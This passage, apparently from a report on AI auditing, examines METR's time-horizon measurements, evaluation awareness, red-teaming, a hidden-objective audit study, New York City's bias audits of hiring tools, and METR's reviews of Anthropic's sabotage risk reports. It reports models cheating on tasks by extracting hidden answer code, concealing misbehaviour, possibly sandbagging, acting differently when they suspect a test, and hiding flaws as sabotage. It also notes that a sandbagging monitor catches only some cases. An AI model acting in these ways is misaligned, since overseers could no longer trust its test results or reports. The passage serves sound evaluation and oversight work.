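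The same formula puts the 99% horizon at about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

### What a 16-hour horizon means

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

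A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every 16-hour task. METR's page gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an engineer's task is one that the model always fails, running the model again won't help.

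The test also compares the model with someone new to the work. An employee who knows a company's software might finish in two hours what takes a contractor a whole day. The tasks are tidier than most jobs too. METR has found that models do worse on messier work, and worse when people judge the result as a whole than when software scores it.

The upper end of the interval around the Mythos Preview result is about 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR described a recent trend of horizons doubling about every four months. At that pace, the interval covers nearly 11 months of progress. Comparisons between models are more certain than this suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models in a similar way.

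### Running out of hard tasks

METR has had trouble finding tasks hard enough for newer models. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR needed evidence beyond the test scores to reach that judgment.

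Cheating makes the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
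|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The rule had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs. Counting those runs as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions.

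More than one rule is reasonable. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, which may be what a security team most wants to know. An auditor would need to settle the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise a company could pick whichever figure kept its model under a limit.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements using longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one task had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Tasks of this kind can reveal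 weaknesses that coding tests miss, but people have to score them, so readers also have to trust the scorers' judgement.

Evaluators also fill the gap with information from the developer. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR used its own tests as supporting evidence. This is closer to how auditors work, but an auditor should also check a good share of those scores.

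### Turning a measurement into audit evidence

An auditor needs a criterion to judge a time horizon against. Suppose an AI company promises to tighten its security before it deploys any model with an 80% horizon above four hours. The model in the worked example, at 3.2 hours, would be under the limit. But if its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, the same slope would put its 80% horizon anywhere from 1.7 to 11 hours. Because much of that range is above four hours, an auditor could not responsibly conclude that the company may deploy the model without tightening its security.

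Some of METR's reports do use a company's criterion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met the threshold. It based this judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because its own measurement had failed.

In other cases METR avoids such a conclusion. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access through Anthropic's programming interface for 10 business days. METR states in its summary that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the company's own determination that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".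 That statement is accurate, but a reader could easily misread it as saying that an outsider had confirmed Anthropic's compliance.

An auditor also has to establish that the model being tested is the one people will use. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how uncertain this can be. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the later version was final, then warned the next day that a bug might have affected the results. METR reran its tests and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

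METR had to take OpenAI's word for which version was final. An auditor could ask for stronger evidence, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which changes if even one weight changes. Matching fingerprints would show that the tested model and the model on the company's servers have the same weights. The auditor would still have to check the filters and instructions around the model.

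METR's result for Mythos Preview applies to the early version it tested in March. A model can become more capable between an early snapshot and its release, so a reassuring result from the snapshot may not hold for the released model. The same problem arises with Claude Mythos 5.2. The summary METR (2026) published in November contains observations from 23 September about a snapshot that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early".

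### What OpenAI told METR about training

Test scores can also mislead an evaluator who doesn't know how the developer trained the model. The developer might have trained it on tasks very similar to those in the test, which would make it look more capable than it is. Training might also have taught the model to hide an ability, or to leave incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

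In August 2025 METR tried to deal with this in its evaluation of GPT-5 by sending OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the results of its monitoring were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the public report omitted some of the checklist's details and wording, but that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions.

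METR published a fuller summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI's assurances included these:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
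- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work inside the company.

METR says it assumed these answers were true and did not independently verify them. To check the second assurance, an auditor could read the code that assigned rewards during training, look at a sample of the rewarded answers and interview the engineers. METR's checklist is still useful without this work, because readers can see which assumptions the conclusions depend on and OpenAI can be held accountable for its written answers if one turns out to be false.

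### METR's view of its own role

After some confusion about whether its early tests were audits, METR explained that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude to have been audited by METR. It described its 2023 work on those models as research collaboration or an informal pilot of what an audit might involve. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to make its findings public, and nobody formally expected the findings to influence the decision to release a model.

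The access was also inadequate. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of, several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and the testers could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested, such as a longer context (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

METR is more financially independent than BDO or the firms that write SOC 2 reports. It relies mainly on donations, and its policy is to refuse money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. However, AI companies give it large amounts of free computing power, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing this would be inconvenient, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to share its next model early.

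The companies have more influence over what METR can publish. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Opus 5.5, and METR then approved the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

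METR sometimes evaluates models without the developer's participation. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists such evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. No company could edit those reports, but METR also had nobody to send a checklist to. METR later obtained much more internal information from Anthropic for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

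### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. It could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can, for example to seem too weak to need restrictions. The defeat devices in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut emissions when the car detected a laboratory test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model might learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

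METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks as tests fairly easily. To look for sandbagging, it examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's chain of thought. An AI monitor read 51 of them and flagged seven, all false alarms, and people read the other 30. METR found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging, but rightly called this evidence weak. The monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier trial, and it can't catch a plan that the model never writes down.

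A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model of that name could often distinguish evaluations from real use even when it did not say so. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test therefore gives a minimum for how often it notices one.

That minimum is already high for some models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

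In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected a test. If it misbehaved 5% of the time otherwise, and suspected a test in 96% of 500 trials, only the other 20 trials could reveal misbehavior. The chance that it would behave well in all 20, giving the evaluator 500 clean results, is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The same model would misbehave about 500 times in 10,000 ordinary jobs where it didn't suspect a test.

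The actual situation may be much better. A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. It might also suspect a test during ordinary work, in which case the suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real use. To find out, an evaluator would need to measure how often the model suspects a test, both in tests and in real use, and compare its behavior with and without the suspicion.

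Models may adapt to who is asking as well as to the setting. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studied this in August 2026. If a model answers safety researchers more carefully than other people, an auditor who writes like a safety researcher will get an unrepresentative sample of its behavior.

In METR's test, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. METR could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that traditional pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. An auditor with that access could examine records of ordinary work inside the company, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

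### Red-teaming

Red-teamers look for any way to make a system go wrong, rather than measuring how often it does. A red-teamer might pretend to be a chemistry teacher, hide a request inside a poem or split a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones. A message that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. OpenAI counted the early access to GPT-4 as part of its red-teaming, so outsiders could have described the same work as red-teaming, an evaluation or an audit.

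Red-teaming can produce strong audit evidence when there is a clear criterion. If a company claims that nobody can get instructions for a nerve agent from its chatbot, one working set of instructions disproves the claim. Failing to get them proves much less, as with a penetration test that finds nothing. Red-teamers choose their attacks instead of sampling them at random, so 1,000 failed attempts can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot would give out such instructions in ordinary use.

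Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 says of its cybersecurity safeguards, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." An accountant giving limited assurance would word a conclusion similarly. However, Anthropic wrote this about its own product, and the sentence means little unless readers know who looked, for how long, and what counts as critical.

An auditor could take those questions further. Suppose a red team finds 12 jailbreaks in May and the company releases the model in June. The auditor could check that somebody recorded all 12, see which ones the engineers fixed, and try them again on the released version. The red team's job is to find jailbreaks, and its members may be working on another model by then.

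### Searching for a hidden objective

Alignment researchers use "audit" in another sense: an alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives that its developers did not want. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find such an objective if someone had planted one.

The researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first gave it invented documents describing flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores and had not just learned the specific exploits it was trained on.

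Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. Their methods included searching the data, provoking odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the objective.

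The result supports Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, but the trial was small, with only four teams and one model. The planted objective also left unusually clear traces, because the training data included documents that explicitly described the flaws. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

The teams looked for concerning behaviour in general, with no list of what would count. That makes their search a risk audit in Mökander and colleagues' terms, but not an audit under a definition that requires stated criteria.

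A developer could supply a criterion by publishing the objectives its model is supposed to have. Any other objective the auditor found would then be a breach. It is harder to know what to conclude when the auditor finds nothing. Marks and colleagues knew the model's hidden objective, so they could tell that the fourth team had failed. In a real audit, that team might have reported that the model was fine.

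Trials with planted objectives could help here, because they measure how often a team finds what it is looking for. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a team finds 75 of them and raises no false alarms. It clears the other 925 models, and 25 of those, or about 2.7%, have a hidden objective. A team that can't find any hidden objectives would clear all 1,000 models, and 10% of them would have one.

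## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City prescribes the calculation that auditors of hiring software must use, whereas the teams that searched for a hidden objective could choose their own methods. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first in the world to require such an audit.

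The city council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after writing detailed rules.

### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. A program that ranks résumés could qualify, but a spreadsheet or junk email filter does not.

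DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the law's scope. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer gives a video-interview score 40% of the weight, and a written test and a manager's rating 30% each, the law covers the video-interview tool. If all three count equally, the law doesn't cover it, even though the score could still decide who gets the job.

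The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could in theory cost an employer about $546,500.

### The auditor, the data and the published summary

An auditor isn't independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, if they work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or if they have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still commission the audit, and the city doesn't keep a list of approved auditors.

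The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and can pool records from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use other data, called test data, but the summary must explain where the test data came from. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant".

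The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. As Cen and Alur note, the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

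selection rate = number selected / number who applied

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool selects 120 men and 63 women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women. The impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70, which means women are 70% as likely as men to be selected.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, then for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations can reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the separate results. If a tool selects 40 of 100 Black men, 20 of 100 Black women, 20 of 100 white men and 40 of 100 white women, men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants. But the tool selects Black women and white men at half the rate of the other two groups.

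When a tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then doesn't need to know what score each employer requires, but the scoring rate can miss a gap in who gets selected. Suppose 100 out of 200 men and 100 out of 200 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of the median for this reason in *Auditing the Audits*.

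### The four-fifths guideline

The city's calculation follows federal guidelines on how employers select staff. Under the four-fifths guideline, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". In the first example, the tool would need to select 72 women instead of 63 to reach 0.8. The guideline is not the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

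Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.30, can comply with the law and keep using the tool. The employer may still be breaking discrimination law, but DCWP doesn't enforce that and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

A ratio also doesn't show how easily chance could have produced it. If a tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one in the 700-applicant example less than 1% of the time. A smaller employer whose tool selects 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women has a slightly worse ratio, 0.67, but chance would produce a gap that wide about a third of the time.

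One of the worked examples in DCWP's rules has the same weakness. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.789 and the only one in the example below 0.8. Selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, provided the summary explains why and still gives the group's numbers. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but it also means that applicants from the smallest groups often get no published ratio.

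### What a bias audit leaves out

A bias audit has an independent reviewer, evidence, a public summary and criteria set by law, so it fits the working definition of an AI audit. The criteria specify how to measure the gap between groups but don't limit how large it can be. The auditor has to report a table of numbers but doesn't have to judge whether the tool is fair.

The law also doesn't require the auditor to check validity, which is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample. The required tests also leave out age and disability, so a tool that scored people's speech could mark down everyone who stammers without affecting the published figures. The auditor doesn't have to ask who can access the interview recordings or who in the company would act on a bad result, whereas the Dutch auditors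 covered both security and governance.

### Criterion audits

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a broader review called a criterion audit, in which an independent outside auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor turns those requirements into conditions specific enough to check, then reviews the company's documents, verifies them and publishes a verdict on each condition. The method borrows from financial auditing, including the idea that auditors need formal training and accreditation.

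For Local Law 144, Lam and colleagues wrote conditions in three areas:

- **Disparate impact:** the company has defined its data, groups and outcomes properly, disclosed the impact ratios and tested whether the gaps are statistically significant.
- **Governance:** somebody is accountable for the risk of bias, has influence over changes to the product, and has carried out their duties.
- **Risk assessment:** the company has identified and evaluated the ways its tool could cause bias.

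Findings in one part of an audit can change the work in another. Suppose a tool displays applicants over several pages, and the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. The auditor checking the impact ratios should then consider whether "selected" should mean appearing on the first page. An auditor who received only a table of results might never learn that page placement mattered.

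In this version, the company does the calculations and the auditor checks them, much as in an attestation engagement. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who run the tests themselves may be less likely to rubber-stamp the results. Their conditions set no minimum impact ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.70 could apparently still pass.

The bigger obstacle is that the law doesn't require the governance and risk sections. An employer can hire a cheaper firm that checks only the ratios, and Lam and colleagues warn that companies may shop around for a lenient auditor. They all work for BABL AI, which sells the broader audit, so they would benefit if lawmakers required it. But they are right that choosing a stricter auditor gives an employer no legal advantage under Local Law 144.

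### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because DCWP kept no public collection. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but not all such software makes decisions that the law covers.

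An earlier study by Wright and colleagues (2024) found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The results look better when researchers count individual ratios than when they count audits with at least one low ratio. Of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample, 96% were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. DCWP's example has 23, and if each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore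 weak evidence against a tool, particularly when the group is small.

Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the results could change if all *x* of the missing applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applied + *x*)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

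In the first example, suppose another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex and all were women. If the tool had rejected all 50, the selection rate for women would be 63/350, or 18%, and the impact ratio would be 0.60. If it had selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.08. Where audits disclosed the number of applicants whose sex or race was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

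At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it couldn't show how the tool treats real applicants. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers appeared to include results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The rules allow employers to share an audit, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

### The case for a narrow audit

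A narrow audit is cheap because the auditor needs little more than a table of applicants and outcomes. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas.ai, developed to automate much of the work. They also found problems that automation doesn't remove, including unreliable data and limited coverage of demographic groups. The Netherlands Court of Audit learned far more about each of the nine algorithms it audited, but it would struggle to examine hundreds of hiring tools every year.

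A fixed formula should also make audits easy to compare and repeat. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one dataset because the auditors reported the same basic figures. But 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Only 13 of the 25 reports found for 2023 had a matching report for 2024, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones.

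Critics say these audits reassure people without informing them, and some of the published claims support this criticism. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed anything.

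The audits' narrow scope is only part of the problem. Even a narrow audit would be cheap and give applicants useful information if it calculated the impact ratio from one employer's own records, at the score that employer uses to choose people for interview. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting the gaps between groups at every score, creating a public collection of audits, and setting clear rules for stating an overall conclusion. They also recommend requiring employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool.

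### An audit of the regulator

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller audited a government agency, not a hiring tool, to determine whether it had an effective system for enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the system "ineffective".

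DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.

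The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP missed problems in the audits it read, but can't show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

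DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so employers that publish nothing may remain hard to catch.

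### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more assertive under Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner early in 2026 after working at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement and notes that DCWP has more money and staff. The warning covers DCWP's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring tools.

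Federal policy may be moving the other way. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June federal memo argued that enforcement over disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. If federal agencies act on that view, the four-fifths guideline will matter less to them. Employers in New York City would still have to publish their impact ratios, because the city's own rules set the formula.

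## METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

METR had no formula to apply when it began reviewing Anthropic's safety claims in 2025, unlike an auditor working under Local Law 144, who can apply the city's formula to a table of applicants without learning much about the company. METR started with draft reports, written answers and interviews. Anthropic gave it more access over time, and by the autumn of 2026 it was studying internal records on unreleased Anthropic models.

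Most of the reviews concern Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR judges whether the conclusion is right and whether the report's reasons for it are good enough. In one case, METR accepted the conclusion but not the reasons given for it.

### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first such report, on sabotage, as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy on severe risks from AI. It published the report with an internal review and one by METR, as the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explains. Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. A model might hide a flaw in a program for a future model to exploit, for example, or tamper with that model's training data.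 Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, mainly for three reasons:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier alignment tests with METR. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had sent OpenAI, then followed up in writing and on calls. It asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had noticed in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. METR published the checklist but could not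 publish Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic cut some short passages from the public version, including details of how it filters training data, and asked METR to say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. METR thought they were, but it asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence on how far its models differed in capability, because METR's conclusion depended on that evidence. The final report described what kind of evidence METR had seen.

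METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was to the second reason. Anthropic expected a model with a hidden motive to give some sign of it, but METR thought a model might act on a bad goal without writing it down, especially if training had put pressure on what the model wrote. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4 and became only slightly less confident in the overall conclusion.

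Some of METR's smaller objections were about Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had cited the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two have little to do with each other, since a model can be easy to trick and still be good at long tasks.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic revised its report during the review. The revisions improved the report, but they also meant that METR's published verdict was on an argument it had helped to improve. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

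### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In its next review, in March 2026, METR published separate verdicts on Anthropic's original and revised arguments, and recommended that people read the first verdict. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic as well as its own evidence, including the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests.

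METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so there could be more. METR was confident partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who had to approve the model before release would not have had that evidence.

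METR's May 2026 review was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic claimed that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

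If all 15 employees who answer a survey say that the model can't replace a researcher, the calculation used earlier for SOC 2 samples still allows for up to 18% of the whole staff to disagree. The few people who have learned to get the most out of a new model could easily be among those who never received the survey.

METR also objected that the report looked only for full automation. AI might be dangerous if it greatly sped up research, even before it could do all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. But its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could, so METR agreed that the risk was very low.

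METR's agreement matters most for deciding whether to worry about Opus 4.6, but its criticism matters more for judging whether Anthropic will notice when a later model becomes dangerous, because the company would presumably use similar methods to find out.

Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions this time, but the report relied heavily on internal evidence not available to the public, such as the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

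### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, which over that period comes to about half a year of one person's time. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company.

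The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that these dates let METR place models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

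On 15 October, nine weeks after METR had started, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. The assessment was nearly over by then, so it is better evidence of what a reviewer can learn from records and interviews than of what one can learn by working inside the company.

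### The estimate of "about twice as fast"

METR published its results on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

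The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it used to rise by 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean it now rises by 19 points a year.

| Method | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
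| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Much of the spread in the second row comes from assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore defend almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

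METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the change look bigger than it was.

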